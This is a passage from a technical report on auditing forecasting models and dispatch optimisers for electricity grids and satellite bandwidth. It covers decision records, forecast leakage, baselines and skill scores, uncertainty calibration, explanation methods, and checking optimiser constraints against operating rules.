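The penalty for taking the missing 1 Gbit/s from either of the first two beams is 1, compared with 3 for the third, so the third beam gets its full 2 Gbit/s. The other two could get 4 and 2, 3 and 3, or anything in between for the same penalty, so two solvers could return different plans and both be right. The operator needs a rule for ties, such as sharing the shortage between the first two beams in proportion to forecast demand, which gives the three beams 3.43, 2.57 and 2 Gbit/s.

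An interface record stores everything that the forecaster passed to the optimiser for one decision, with versions and times. If the operator adds the constraints, the plan and the approval, an outsider can reconstruct the whole decision from that record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes such evidence from ordinary logs, which engineers use to find faults. It proposes one record per decision, with each part of the system adding what it did. For financial software, *Beyond LLM Wrappers* (2026) lists similar contents for a record of each solver run, including the objective and a snapshot of the inputs.

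For the satellite plan, the record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Issue time | 13:50 UTC | To confirm that the forecast came before the plan, and how old it was |
| Period covered | 14:00–14:10 UTC | To find the matching outcomes |
| Units | Gbit/s, average traffic arriving | To avoid confusing demand with traffic delivered |
| Values | 4, 3 and 2 | To know what the optimiser received |
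| Stated uncertainty | None, the values are averages | To know whether the optimiser could have allowed for higher demand |
| Model and data versions | Forecaster 2.3, traffic counts to 13:45 | To produce the same forecast again |
| Flag for untested conditions | Off | To see whether the operator had a warning about the forecast |
| Manual edits | None | To separate the model's errors from people's |
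| Constraint set | Version 12: capacity 8, weights 1, 1 and 3 | To apply the limits and priorities of that day |
| Solver settings | Version 5.1, optimality gap 0, ties shared in proportion to forecast | To explain why the solver returned this plan and not an equally good one |
| Plan | 3.43, 2.57 and 2.00, weighted unmet demand 1.00 | To have a result to reproduce |
| Approval | Duty engineer, 13:54, no changes, sent 13:55 | To know who accepted the plan and whether the same plan went out |

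An outsider can confirm this plan by hand. At least 1 Gbit/s must go unserved, and each unserved Gbit/s adds a penalty of at least 1, so no plan can have a total penalty below 1. Without the weights, the outsider might assume that all beams count equally and expect 3.56, 2.67 and 1.78 Gbit/s. The third beam's extra capacity would then look like an error or favouritism. The weights may change often, since *Chance-Constrained Joint Beam Hopping Scheduling and Bandwidth Allocation for LEO Satellites* predicts that future service agreements will adapt to traffic and available capacity.

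Some satellites would plan much faster than this. *The Impact of Demand Forecasting on Delay and Jitter* (2026) describes a planner that reads a traffic counter for each area every 15 milliseconds, forecasts the next period and divides it into 15 slots. At that speed the satellite would make 5.76 million plans a day, too many for people to approve individually, so they would have to approve the planning rule in advance. The record could store the counter readings and program versions so that an auditor could recalculate any forecast and plan. It should also include the planning period, because Demirci and colleagues found that the period affected data loss more than the choice of forecaster did.

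### Protecting and keeping the records

No single person should be able to change both a forecast and the plan based on it. The forecaster needs permission to add forecasts but not to alter old ones, and the optimiser needs permission only to read them. Staff who override a value should add a new entry and leave the original in place.

Auditors don't always need the customer data behind a forecast. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026), a design for energy forecasting, gives each batch of measurements an identifier and a hash, a short code computed from the data. If the data change, so does the hash. Operators can then trace a batch through any repairs to the forecast and the resulting market bid without opening complete user histories.

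Hashes also help to reveal tampering. If each record contains the hash of the one before it, an altered record will no longer match the hash stored in the next. An insider who controls the whole store could still recalculate every hash, so the operator should regularly give the latest one to an outsider, such as the regulator. *AIREP* (2026), a proposed format for evidence about AI decisions, points to a more formal version in the internet standard RFC 9943, under which a separate service registers signed statements and issues receipts. These methods can show that nobody changed an entry, but not that it was true when it was recorded.

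An operator should keep its records at least until nobody can reopen the payments that depend on them, which is a better guide than the EU's six-month minimum for high-risk systems. In August 2026, *Department of Market Monitoring report* (Hildebrandt, 2026) estimated that a settlement error had inflated a May credit to areas run by the utility PacifiCorp. CAISO had reported $1.05 million, while the report's estimate was about $386,000. A Utility Dive article about preparing for a cybersecurity standard suggests asking suppliers for a complete trail of any decision from the past three years, which seems a sensible starting point.

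*Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, warns that keeping old versions and approval records takes storage and discipline, and that closer monitoring creates more review work. An operator can reduce the storage needed by saving each model version once and referring to it in every record.

### Safety margins on both sides

Even with a clear boundary, two teams can each add a margin for the same risk without knowing that the other has done so. Suppose the satellite's forecasting team raises the emergency beam's forecast by 20%, from 2 to 2.4 Gbit/s, and the planning team then reserves 20% more than the forecast. Each team could truthfully tell an auditor that it had added 20%, but the beam gets 2.88 Gbit/s, 44% above expected demand, and the other two beams share 5.12 Gbit/s instead of 6.

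The planning team's margin is visible in the constraint set. If the record labels 2.4 as an average, the forecasting team's margin is hidden at first, but it becomes visible over time because the recorded forecasts average 2.4 while actual demand averages 2. The safest arrangement is for the forecaster to pass on its expected value without any added margin, along with its stated uncertainty, and for the operator to put every margin in the constraints.

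CAISO may have had an overlap of this kind. Its operators can raise the demand target when they commit extra plants a day ahead, and in May 2026 it also began buying a reserve for differences between day-ahead and real-time conditions. Hildebrandt notes that the reserve is meant to address much of the same uncertainty as the operators' adjustments. The average adjustment fell from 835 MW in July 2025 to 125 MW in July 2026. CAISO's *Extended Day-Ahead Market Performance July Report* (2026) counts 139 hours with an adjustment, down from 452 a year earlier, and attributes the decrease to the new reserve and to resource sharing with neighbouring areas.

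This suggests that operators avoided much of the double counting. But CAISO and its new partners still secured an average of 1,550 MW of upward capacity in that later commitment step from May to July 2026, compared with 1,470 MW for CAISO alone a year earlier. To find the total protection, an auditor would have to compare the manual adjustment, the reserve and any other margin for the same hour.

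### Forecasts edited to force a plan

In the three-plant example, the optimiser starts plant B if the forecast is above about 936 MW. An operator who wants B running can raise the forecast from 920 to 940 MW. The new plan is correct for 940 MW and passes every check. The operator may have had good reason to want B, but the record now shows that preference as a prediction.

CAISO lets operators adjust the load forecasts in its real-time markets, both to correct errors and to create spare ramping capacity, which lets power stations raise their output quickly. For the hour ending at 7 p.m. in 2025, operators added an average of about 1,400 MW to the forecast in the 15-minute market but only 430 MW in the 5-minute market. Both markets serve the same demand, so operators probably added much of the difference to create spare capacity. CAISO's monitors say the difference contributes to higher prices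 in the 15-minute market.

An auditor can detect forecast edits made to change the plan if the record contains both the original and the edited forecast. Such edits will tend to go in one direction and end just above a level that changes the plan, while actual demand stays closer to the original forecast. The auditor also needs the reason for each edit. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes recording who made a decision, why, what it applied to and which documents supported it, and the same entry would suit a forecast edit.

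An operator who wants to change a plant's output would do better to instruct the plant directly and leave the forecast alone. CAISO, California's grid operator, already has a procedure for this, called exceptional dispatch, and logs reasons such as voltage support or testing a new plant. An auditor can then judge the forecast and the operator's intervention separately.

### Plans that change the demand

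A plan can also change the data that the forecaster later learns from. In the satellite example, the first two beams deliver 3.43 and 2.57 Gbit/s because the plan gives them no more. If the forecaster learns from delivered traffic, its next forecast could be 3.43, 2.57 and 2. These add up to 8, so the forecast no longer shows a shortage, although users still want 9. Counting arriving traffic instead, as *The Impact of Demand Forecasting on Delay and Jitter* does, reduces the problem but may not remove it, because people who get poor service may give up and send less.

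Wind and solar data have a similar weakness. When a market operator instructs a wind farm to produce less than it could, the meter records the output the plan allowed, not what the wind could have supplied. In CAISO's real-time market area, such reductions in wind and solar output rose by about 22% in 2025.

Data centres that cut their demand on request create the same difficulty for load forecasts. Utility Dive reports modelling by Boston University researchers in which AI workloads could offer flexibility of 18% to 55% of their average power use. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1,000 MW, the operator requests a cut of 200 MW, and demand comes to 800 MW. The forecast correctly predicted demand without the request, but comparing it with actual demand shows an error of 200 MW. If engineers retrain the forecaster on that result, it may predict 800 MW next time. The optimiser would then plan no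 cut, and demand would reach 1,000 MW.

The recorded errors will cluster in periods when the operator intervened. An auditor can check for this by comparing errors in those periods with errors in similar periods without intervention, if the operator has linked each outcome to the plan in force. For periods with intervention, the operator should store both the measured value and an estimate of what it would have been without the plan. That estimate is also a prediction, so it needs its own label and model version.

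## Auditing the forecaster

An auditor who has the interface record can test the forecaster separately from the optimiser. The auditor starts with the data, because a fault there can invalidate every later score. After tracing the data, the auditor checks them for information that nobody had when the forecast was due. The auditor then tests the forecaster on successive later periods and compares it with a baseline, a simple forecast that a learned model must beat. Finally, the auditor tests the forecaster on the hours and places where errors have the worst consequences.

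### Tracing the data

The auditor asks where each input and outcome came from, what it measures and which version the engineers used. Khan, Bakht and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* for a 16-kilowatt solar plant in Porto, whose output they forecast a day ahead from a weather model. They found 1,069 hours with no recorded output and left them blank, because a model tested on filled-in values is partly scored on how well it reproduces the filling rule. Some cloud fractions, which should lie between 0 and 1, were far too high, and one was 31.7. The times also didn't match, because the weather model gave the sunlight at one instant and the meter gave average power over the previous hour. Averaging the sunlight at the two ends of each hour raised its correlation with output from 0.889 to 0.912.

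The outcomes used to score a forecaster may themselves be estimates. Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, tested forecasters on a public dataset for Texas. The load figures are measurements, but the "actual" wind and solar output comes from weather models and formulas that convert weather into power. A forecaster that scores well on the wind and solar figures matches modelled output, which may differ from what the turbines and solar panels produced.

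Measured outcomes can also change after publication. Alfalah (2026), in *The Hidden Look-Ahead*, downloaded the same British data in June and October 2026. The wind generation figures had changed for every day from 30 April to 31 May, with a median change of 0.9%, and the archive kept only the latest values. If a forecaster uses recent output as an input, training it on revised figures gives it better data than it will have in use.

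### Information that arrived too late

Archives label a weather forecast with the time when the weather model started, but customers receive it hours later. Someone rebuilding a past decision from the latest run that started before an auction closed may therefore use a forecast that had not yet been published. Alfalah compared the publication times of 128,656 forecast runs with the closing times of two British electricity auctions between 2022 and 2026. For the American GFS weather model and the day-ahead auction, the latest run that started before the auction closed was still unpublished at closing time on 0.6% of winter days and 99.8% of summer days.

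The cause was the change to summer time. The GFS run that starts at 06:00 UTC came out at about 09:33 UTC. The auction closes at 09:50 British time, which is 09:50 UTC in winter but 08:50 UTC in summer, before the run came out. An auditor who checked only winter days would have found almost nothing wrong.

Alfalah compared mean absolute errors to measure the effect of using weather-model runs that were not yet available. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the errors, ignoring their direction, so a forecast that is 20 MW too high in one hour and 40 MW too low in the next has an MAE of 30 MW. Using these runs made the inputs look up to 24% more accurate or almost 9% less accurate, depending on the weather model, the auction, the season and the quantity forecast. An auditor therefore can't correct a test that used them by subtracting a standard amount, and the engineers have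 to run it again.

For the new test, Alfalah recommends using only runs whose values had stopped changing by the deadline, and allowing time to process them. With the German ICON weather model in summer, allowing even five minutes for processing meant using a run six hours older.

Published research can have the same fault. *Energy-Arena* (Kleinebrahm, Berrisch and colleagues, 2026) points to studies of day-ahead electricity prices that used public wind and solar forecasts released after 18:00, although the market had closed at 12:00. Some traders may have had similar forecasts of their own by noon, but the researchers generally didn't state that they were assuming this. The paper's testing platform, also called Energy-Arena, prevents the problem by accepting forecasts only before a deadline and scoring them once the outcomes are known. An operator can test a new forecaster the same way by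 running it alongside the old one for some months without acting on its output.

### Testing on later periods

To test on historical data, engineers fit the forecaster to an early period, test it on the period that follows, then move both periods forward and repeat. Many software tools instead shuffle all the hours and hold some back at random. Neighbouring hours share the same weather, so this method trains the forecaster on near-copies of the test hours.

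Khan and colleagues measured the effect with one model. They used the root-mean-square error, which squares errors before averaging so that large ones count for more, and expressed it as a percentage of the plant's capacity. The error was 11.02% with shuffled hours and 11.63% when they retrained the model every month and tested it on the following period. The difference is only 0.6 points, but that is almost three times the spread among their seven best models, so shuffling could easily have made an inferior model look like the best one.

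### Comparing with a baseline forecast

An error of 11.6% means little until the auditor knows how well a simple method would have done on the same hours. The usual comparison is the skill score:

**skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error).**

A skill of zero means the forecaster is as accurate as the baseline, and a negative skill means it is worse. The errors Khan and colleagues reported for the Porto plant show how heavily the result depends on the choice of baseline. Their best model had an error of 11.61%.

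| Baseline forecast | Baseline's error | Best model's skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness from two days earlier, adjusted for the sun's position | 22.74% | 49% |
| Average output for that month and hour | 17.42% | 33% |
| Straight-line formula using only forecast sunlight | 14.10% | 18% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise this model as cutting errors by half or by less than a fifth, depending on the baseline. The auditor should insist on comparisons with both the strongest simple baseline available and the forecaster the operator already uses.

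Australia's market operator makes that second comparison before it lets outside forecasts into its dispatch optimiser. Owners of large wind and solar plants in the eastern states can supply their own forecasts for five minutes ahead. Under AEMO's *Semi-Scheduled Generation Dispatch Self-Forecast* (2023), a new forecast is first tested for at least eight weeks without being used in the optimiser. It must arrive at least ten seconds before the interval starts in 95% of cases, and its MAE and root-mean-square error must be no higher than those of AEMO's own forecast. The test leaves out intervals in which the plan held a plant below its potential, unless the plant reported what it could have produced.

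This is a good model for other operators because the baseline is demanding and the rule leaves little room for argument. But eight weeks can miss a whole season, and the averages weight all eligible intervals equally, so a forecast that does slightly better on ordinary afternoons and much worse on stormy ones could still pass.

### Scoring forecasts of uncertainty

MAE suits a forecast that consists of one number. For a quantile, auditors use the pinball loss. It charges different rates for errors in the two directions. For a 95% quantile:

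**loss = 0.95 × (demand − forecast) if demand is higher, or 0.05 × (forecast − demand) if demand is lower.**

Suppose the forecast's 95% quantile is 1,000 MW. If demand reaches 1,050 MW, the loss is 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. If demand is 920 MW, the loss is 0.05 × 80 = 4. For other quantiles, the probability *q* replaces 0.95 and 1 − *q* replaces 0.05. A lower average loss is better.

A forecaster can't improve its expected score by misstating the quantile. Suppose demand has a 5% chance of exceeding 1,000 MW. Raising the forecast from 1,000 MW by one megawatt adds 0.05 to the loss in the other 95% of cases and saves 0.95 in the 5%. Averaged over all cases, each effect is 0.0475, so they cancel. If demand exceeded 1,000 MW more often, a higher forecast would lower the average loss.

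Auditors also check calibration by counting how often demand falls within the forecast's 90% intervals, which should be about 900 of every 1,000 hours. Calibration alone isn't enough, because an interval from zero to a plant's full capacity always contains the plant's output but is useless for planning. Auditors should also compare interval widths or use the pinball loss, which penalises needless width.

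### Peak hours and the role of chance

A forecaster's overall coverage can hide poor performance at peak hours. Suppose its 90% intervals contain demand in 858 of 1,000 hours, which looks slightly low but tolerable. The sample includes 100 peak hours, four on each of 25 evenings, and the intervals contain demand in only 70 of them. Coverage in the other 900 hours is 87.6%, close to the target. At peak, when errors do more harm, the forecaster misses three times as often as it should.

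Before blaming the forecaster, the auditor has to check whether chance could explain why it covered only 858 of the 1,000 hours. The hours aren't independent, because a weather model that misses a heatwave can make the demand forecast wrong all evening. If they were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would cover 900 on average, with a standard deviation of about 9.5, so 858 would be more than four standard deviations too low. Dependence between hours makes a shortfall this large more likely to happen by chance.

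At the opposite extreme, all the hours in a day succeed or fail together. The 1,000 hours then amount to about 42 separate cases, and the standard deviation of the coverage rises from about 1 percentage point to 4.6. The overall coverage of 85.8% is less than one standard deviation below 90%, so it could easily be chance. The 100 peak hours amount to 25 cases, with a standard deviation of 6 points. Their coverage of 70% is more than three standard deviations below 90%, which is hard to explain as luck even on this cautious assumption.

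Real data lie between the two extremes. One way to measure the uncertainty is to resample blocks of days instead of single hours, as Alfalah did with seven-day blocks.

The auditor should also choose the peak hours before seeing the outcomes, for instance by time of day. When Khan and colleagues sorted hours by the solar plant's measured output, their model overestimated output in overcast hours by 1.65 kilowatts, a tenth of the plant's capacity. They note that part of this bias comes from the sorting, which selects hours that turned out duller than forecast. An auditor who defines peaks by the highest actual demand will similarly tend to find underestimates, even with a good forecaster.

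Errors in different places can cancel out. If a forecast is 100 MW too high in the north and 100 MW too low in the south, the national total is right, but the resulting plan may overload the line between them. The auditor should therefore score the forecast separately for each area that has its own constraint.

One year of records is weak evidence about rare events, as the 0.43% threshold for starting plant B showed. Suppose daily peak demand should exceed a certain limit once in 200 days. Even if it never does so in a full year, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 122. To rule out a rate above 1 in 200 with 95% confidence, the auditor would need about 600 independent days with demand within the limit. At the expected rate, recording ten days above the limit would take five and a half years on average, by which time the grid has probably changed. Hourly data would add more readings,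 but they would cover the same heatwaves.

For events rarer than about 1 in 200, the auditor therefore needs either many years of data or stress tests, in which engineers rerun the forecaster on the worst days on record, raise the temperature inputs by several degrees, or cut off a weather feed. These tests can expose faults that ordinary scores can't. Khan and colleagues note that forecasters built from decision trees, among the most common kinds, can't extrapolate beyond their training data. If the hottest day in the data was 38 °C, such a forecaster may predict almost the same demand at 42 °C. A stress test would reveal this flat response, but not how often 42 °C will occur.

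### Conformal prediction and its limits

Engineers can often repair intervals that are too narrow. Conformal prediction widens them by a margin calculated from errors on data that the forecaster hasn't trained on. In the most common version, engineers set aside *n* past hours. For each hour they calculate how far the outcome lay outside the interval, with a negative number if it lay inside. The margin is then:

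**the *k*-th smallest of these numbers, where *k* = (*n* + 1) × the target coverage, rounded up.**

With nine hours and a target of 80%, *k* is 8. If the eighth-smallest number is 30 MW, the engineers widen every future interval by 30 MW at each end. Real applications use far more than nine hours. At the Porto plant, Khan and colleagues' intervals should have contained 80% of outcomes but contained only 64.5%. Widening them by 0.32 kW at each end raised coverage over the following year to 81.7%, and the average width grew from 3.45 to 4.07 kW.

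The method works with any forecaster, however opaque. Coverage is mathematically guaranteed to reach the target on average if the past and future hours are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Time series satisfy this condition only approximately. If a large data centre opens after the calibration period, for example, the guarantee no longer applies to the old margin.

The other limit is that coverage is an average across all hours. In the example with 100 peak hours, a wider margin could raise total coverage to 900 of 1,000 hours by covering 820 of the ordinary hours and 80 of the peak hours. The forecaster would then meet its overall target but still miss one peak hour in five. The engineers could calculate a separate margin for peak hours, but they would have fewer past cases to base it on. A margin also doesn't correct the central forecast. After calibration,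 the median forecast for the Porto plant was still well above actual output on the cloudiest days.

### What feature attribution can reveal

None of these tests requires the auditor to understand how the forecaster works. Control room staff still want to know why a forecast is high, and the most common way to answer them is SHAP, which divides a forecast among its inputs.

Suppose a forecaster has two inputs, the temperature and whether it is a working day, and predicts 920 MW for a hot working day.

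1. The starting point is its average forecast over a set of past days, 800 MW.
2. Engineers fix the temperature at today's value and average the forecasts over past values of the other input. The result is 880 MW.
3. They do the same with only the type of day fixed and get 820 MW.
4. With both inputs fixed, the forecast is 920 MW.

If temperature comes first, it adds 80 MW and the working day adds 40 MW. If the working day comes first, it adds 20 MW and temperature adds 100 MW. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 90 MW to temperature and 30 MW to the working day, which together make up the 120 MW difference between the average and the forecast. With more inputs, SHAP averages over every possible order. Fast methods can calculate this average exactly for forecasters built from decision trees.

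Measuring how much each input contributes to a forecast can expose faults. A large contribution from a field filled in only the next day suggests leaked information. If temperature contributes nothing on a very hot day, a sensor may be stuck. An auditor can also see whether a forecaster has come to depend on one weather station.

But the calculation doesn't use actual demand, so the attribution is the same whether demand turns out to be 920 MW or 1,050 MW. Suppose an engineer's mistake lowers every forecast by 100 MW. The starting point falls from 800 to 700 MW, while temperature still contributes 90 MW and the working day 30 MW. A manager who sees only that heat raised the forecast will find the explanation as convincing as before. A plausible attribution shows that the forecaster uses its inputs as people expect, but its forecasts can still be badly wrong.

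Attributions can also depend on which inputs the engineers included. When Khan and colleagues retrained a solar model on five different periods, the ranking of its inputs hardly changed. But when they removed four inputs that largely duplicated others, the sun's height in the sky rose from a low rank to second place, while the error barely changed, from 11.79% to 11.85%. The plant was the same, so the ranking describes the model rather than what drives the plant's output.

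They suggest checking SHAP against permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures how much the error grows. Unlike SHAP, it uses the actual outcomes. The two methods agreed on the three most important inputs to the solar model. But shuffling can create impossible combinations of inputs, such as strong sunlight at night.

*The Essential Role for Explainable AI (XAI) in AI/ML*, a presentation from ERCOT (Tirupati and Fu, 2025), lists better forecasts among the benefits of explanation methods for large consumers that can cut their demand. Explanations may well help engineers find and fix a fault, but the presentation gives no measurements, so an auditor should ask for the forecast scores before and after the fix.

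### Forecasters that people can read directly

An operator can avoid after-the-fact explanations by using a forecaster that is interpretable by design, such as a short formula or a small decision tree. The loss of accuracy varies. On the solar plant, linear regression, which adds up the inputs with fixed weights, had an error of 12.32%, compared with 11.61% for the best neural network, a difference of about 0.12 kilowatts. A single decision tree did slightly worse, at 12.99%.

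A formula is interpretable only if a person can make sense of the whole of it. The regression used 21 inputs, many of which overlapped, so its weights can be as hard to interpret as SHAP values. The formula whose only input is forecast sunlight is easy for anyone to follow, but its error was 14.10%.

The gap was larger in a test on electricity demand. *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty* (Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang, 2026) compared eight forecasters on data from California, New England and an anonymous North American utility. In California, DLinear, a simple linear model, had a mean absolute error of 843 MW, compared with 567 MW for the best model. This difference probably overstates the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model, because DLinear treats each series separately and so did not use temperature to predict demand.

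If the gap is small, the readable forecaster is the better choice for an operator. If it is large, the readable one is still useful as a baseline, because a sudden disagreement between the two forecasters is a reason to look more closely.

### General-purpose models and AI weather forecasts

The best model in that test, Chronos-2, is a time-series foundation model. Its developers trained it on a large collection of series from many fields, so it can forecast a new series without further training. Kaljevic and colleagues tested day-ahead forecasts from four such models and four that they trained from scratch. They used about three and a half years of data for training, six months for validation and one year for the final test.

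They also varied the quality of the information about the next day, such as temperature and solar output. They first supplied the exact values and then added random noise. At noise level 1, the noise was as large as the typical error of a simple statistical forecast of each input. These are the errors for California, where TimesNet was the best of the models trained from scratch:

| Information about the next day | Chronos-2 with extra training on local data, MAE | TimesNet, MAE |
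|---|---|---|
| None | 567 MW | 698 MW |
| Exact | 479 MW | 549 MW |
| Noise level 0.5 | 523 MW | 555 MW |
| Noise level 1 | 590 MW | 572 MW |
| Noise level 5 | 866 MW | 846 MW |

At noise level 1, Chronos-2 did worse than it had with no information about the next day. A test with exact next-day weather, which no operator has, would have hidden this. The noise was independent from hour to hour, whereas real weather errors tend to persist, so the noise level at which weather data stops helping may differ in practice. The results also lack a very simple baseline, such as demand in the same hour last week.

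The *FETS Benchmark* (2026), a broader comparison covering 54 energy datasets, produced a similar ranking. Foundation models that could use information such as weather did best overall, without any local training. Chronos-2 had a median normalised error of 0.472 and TiRex-2 had 0.474. That difference is too small to justify choosing one over the other, and a median over 54 datasets does not show how accurate either model would be for one operator on winter evenings.

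Foundation models make leakage harder to rule out because the test data may have been in their training data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 of these models. Only 6% of the 401 datasets had never been used to train any of the models. Some developers had trained on an Australian electricity demand dataset that others used as an unseen test. Leakage can also be indirect, for instance when a model has trained on a neighbouring region's demand during the same heatwave.

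How much this inflates scores is uncertain. Meyer and colleagues cite cases in which leakage improved test results by more than 50%. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, found a much smaller effect with an earlier version of Chronos. They compared rain gauges whose records were in the model's training data with similar gauges whose records were not. After they adjusted for difficulty, any advantage on the gauges in the training data was below about 6%. Rain gauge records are very different from electricity demand data, and Yang and colleagues don't claim that leakage is harmless in general.

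An operator can mostly avoid the question of whether the test data was in the model's training data by testing on its own data from after the model's release. The operator should compare every candidate with the baseline on the same days, since all of them look good in a mild year.

Yang and colleagues also found that a common error measure hardly differed between models. About 73% of the days were dry, so good and bad models alike usually gave a central forecast of zero. Solar forecasts have the same problem at night, and AEMO leaves night-time intervals out of its solar assessments. Before relying on a measure, an auditor should check that a deliberately bad forecast scores worse on it.

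AI is also changing the weather forecasts that go into these models. Alfalah's archive includes AIFS, the AI weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2026, power forecasts based on AIFS typically reached customers 5.4 hours after the start of the run, compared with 5.8 hours for the centre's conventional high-resolution model over 2022–2026. The AIFS values stopped changing within minutes of publication, while the conventional ones kept changing for more than an hour. This makes it easier to reconstruct what a forecaster received from AIFS.

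Alfalah didn't compare the accuracy of AIFS with that of other weather models, and the AIFS records in the archive covered no winter days. An operator that switches to AI weather inputs is in effect using a new forecaster and should test it again. Good summer results wouldn't be enough to approve it for winter peaks.

### How grid operators publish their accuracy

Some grid operators already publish much of what an auditor needs. Britain's system operator, NESO, reports every month on its day-ahead forecasts. According to its *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026), demand forecast errors averaged 813 MW that month, up from 584 MW in July 2025 and 525 MW over the previous five Julys. The largest error was 4.1 GW, in the early evening of 1 July. Wind forecasts improved, with an average error of 3.2% of capacity compared with a five-year average of 4.3%.

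In the report, NESO is unusually candid about the causes of its forecast errors. It names solar power as the largest influence on the demand error and also blames IT faults during a move to new systems. It lists the worst days with a reason for each, and reports that one demand forecast and four wind forecasts were published late. NESO was rebuilding its demand models with machine learning and expected to start using them in the third quarter of 2026, later than planned.

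Outsiders can check such figures because the forecasts and outcomes are public. The consultancy Watt-Logic calculated that the average error in Britain's day-ahead demand forecasts rose from around 600 MW in the early years of its data to 800 MW in the first half of 2026. It attributes the rise to solar panels, batteries and electric cars, which make demand on the grid harder to predict.

Neither set of figures shows whether the forecaster got worse or its task got harder. NESO compares each month's errors with its own past errors, not with those of a baseline forecast for the same half-hours. If the error of a simple baseline had also risen by half since the earlier Julys, the extra solar power would be a convincing explanation. If it had hardly changed, the forecaster or the IT systems would more likely be at fault. The wind forecasts, too, may have improved because the task got easier,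 since high pressure kept winds low and steady for much of July.

Australia also has a formal review. The principles in AEMO's *2024 Forecasting Best Practice Compliance Report* (2024) are that forecasts should be as accurate as possible and unbiased, and that their main inputs, assumptions and methods should be disclosed. AEMO has to explain to the regulator where its reliability forecast follows the guidelines and where it doesn't. This makes it easier to question a forecast's assumptions before the outcome is known, whereas monthly error figures are only available afterwards. The principles don't set a maximum error, so someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

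### Passing, limiting or rejecting a forecaster

The auditor and the operator should agree on the criteria before anyone sees the results. Otherwise it is too easy to find an average that makes the forecaster look acceptable.

An auditor should reject a forecaster if the operator can't reproduce its past forecasts from the records, or if its good scores depend on information that arrived too late to use in the real forecasts and nobody can rerun the test without it. The auditor should also reject a forecaster that does no better than the baseline in the hours that matter most, even if its annual average is excellent. The auditor shouldn't reject a forecaster just because its model is opaque. If an attribution looks strange, the auditor should investigate it, and reject the forecaster on those grounds only if this reveals a fault that the engineers can't fix.

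To pass without restrictions, a forecaster should beat the strongest simple baseline on later data from every season. Its prediction intervals should have the stated coverage both overall and in peak hours, within the sampling error calculated across separate days. Its bias should be small in each area that has its own constraint. It should also respond sensibly in stress tests and deliver its forecasts on time.

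Many forecasters will fall between these two outcomes, and the auditor can approve them for limited use. The limits should match the evidence. A forecaster tested only from April to September could run in summer, with the operator keeping its previous one for winter. The forecaster that covered 70 of 100 peak hours could be approved for the rest of the day if it also beats the baseline in those hours. For the evening peak, the operator would use another forecast or add a margin calculated from past peak-hour errors, and record it as a margin. The auditor could lift the limit once there are enough new evenings to show that peak-hour coverage has recovered. Another 25 would be too few, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster's coverage could fall anywhere from about 78% to 100%.

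## Auditing the optimiser

An auditor can test the optimiser without waiting for data from more evenings. The auditor matches every constraint to a written operating rule and checks the constraint's data. The auditor also verifies each plan with a separate program, runs the optimiser on cases with known answers, and examines the weights in the objective. These checks go further than market software certification, which mostly compares code with a written formulation and assumes the formulation is correct.

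### Matching constraints to operating rules

The auditor first needs an inventory that lists each constraint with the rule behind it, the source of its numbers and the dates when it applied. A constraint with no rule behind it may be left over from equipment that no longer exists, and it can make plans needlessly expensive. It is more dangerous for the software to omit a rule, because the optimiser will break that rule whenever doing so saves money. The auditor therefore has to start with the rules and the equipment and check the software against them, since a list extracted from the software would have the same omissions.

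AEMO's *Constraint Formulation Guidelines* describe how a limit becomes a constraint in eastern Australia. The companies that own the lines send AEMO "limit advice", such as a line's rating or an equation for the largest stable flow. AEMO checks that the advice is reasonable but doesn't recalculate it. It then writes the constraint, tests it and loads it into the dispatch software, where staff switch groups of constraints on and off as equipment goes in and out of service.

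AEMO publishes the terms of each constraint and the periods when each constraint group was active. It also lists the constraints that staff blocked but left in an active group. An auditor needs this list too, because a blocked constraint appears in the inventory but has no effect on the plan.

Western Australia's Economic Regulation Authority has reviewed the whole process of turning limits into constraints. Its draft *Limit Advice and Constraint Equations Review 2025* (2025) found that AEMO and the network company, Western Power, both had robust processes, but that the quality of internal documentation was uneven. AEMO (2025) only partly supported the call for more documentation, arguing that its wiki pages and flow charts worked well and made changes faster. A wiki is good enough for an audit if it keeps dated old versions, because the auditor needs the instructions that applied on the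 day of the plan.

### The numbers and physics behind a limit

A circuit can carry only as much power as its lowest-rated component. Suppose engineers replace a 600 MW conductor with a 700 MW one, but a switch at the end of the line can handle only 620 MW. The correct limit is now 620 MW. An optimiser that still uses the 600 MW limit will waste some capacity, and one that uses 700 MW can overload the switch.

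In *Limit Advice and Constraint Equation Effectiveness Review*, an engineering assessment for the Western Australian regulator, Bryant (2025) followed such ratings through the system. Engineers learn by email that new equipment is in service and update separate databases for conductors and protection settings. A master database combines these, and Western Power sends AEMO a spreadsheet of the changes. Bryant found that people checked the data at sensible points. An auditor elsewhere can pick a few power lines and trace each limit from the equipment to the plan, looking for emails that were not sent or new ratings that were not passed on from their database.

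Some limits are approximate even when the data are current. AEMO's dispatch software accepts only linear constraints, in which each plant's output counts in fixed proportion, but voltage and stability don't change in proportion to output. Western Power therefore simulates many combinations of load and generation, finds the largest stable flow in each, and fits an equation to the results. The equation has to cover 95% of the critical cases. Bryant considers this normal practice in Australia. AEMO also adds a margin, compares new constraints with measured data before using them, and monitors the grid in real time as a backup. An auditor should still find out what the other 5% of cases have in common. If they are scattered, the margin may be enough, but if most are hot, still evenings, the equation fails when the grid is under the most strain.

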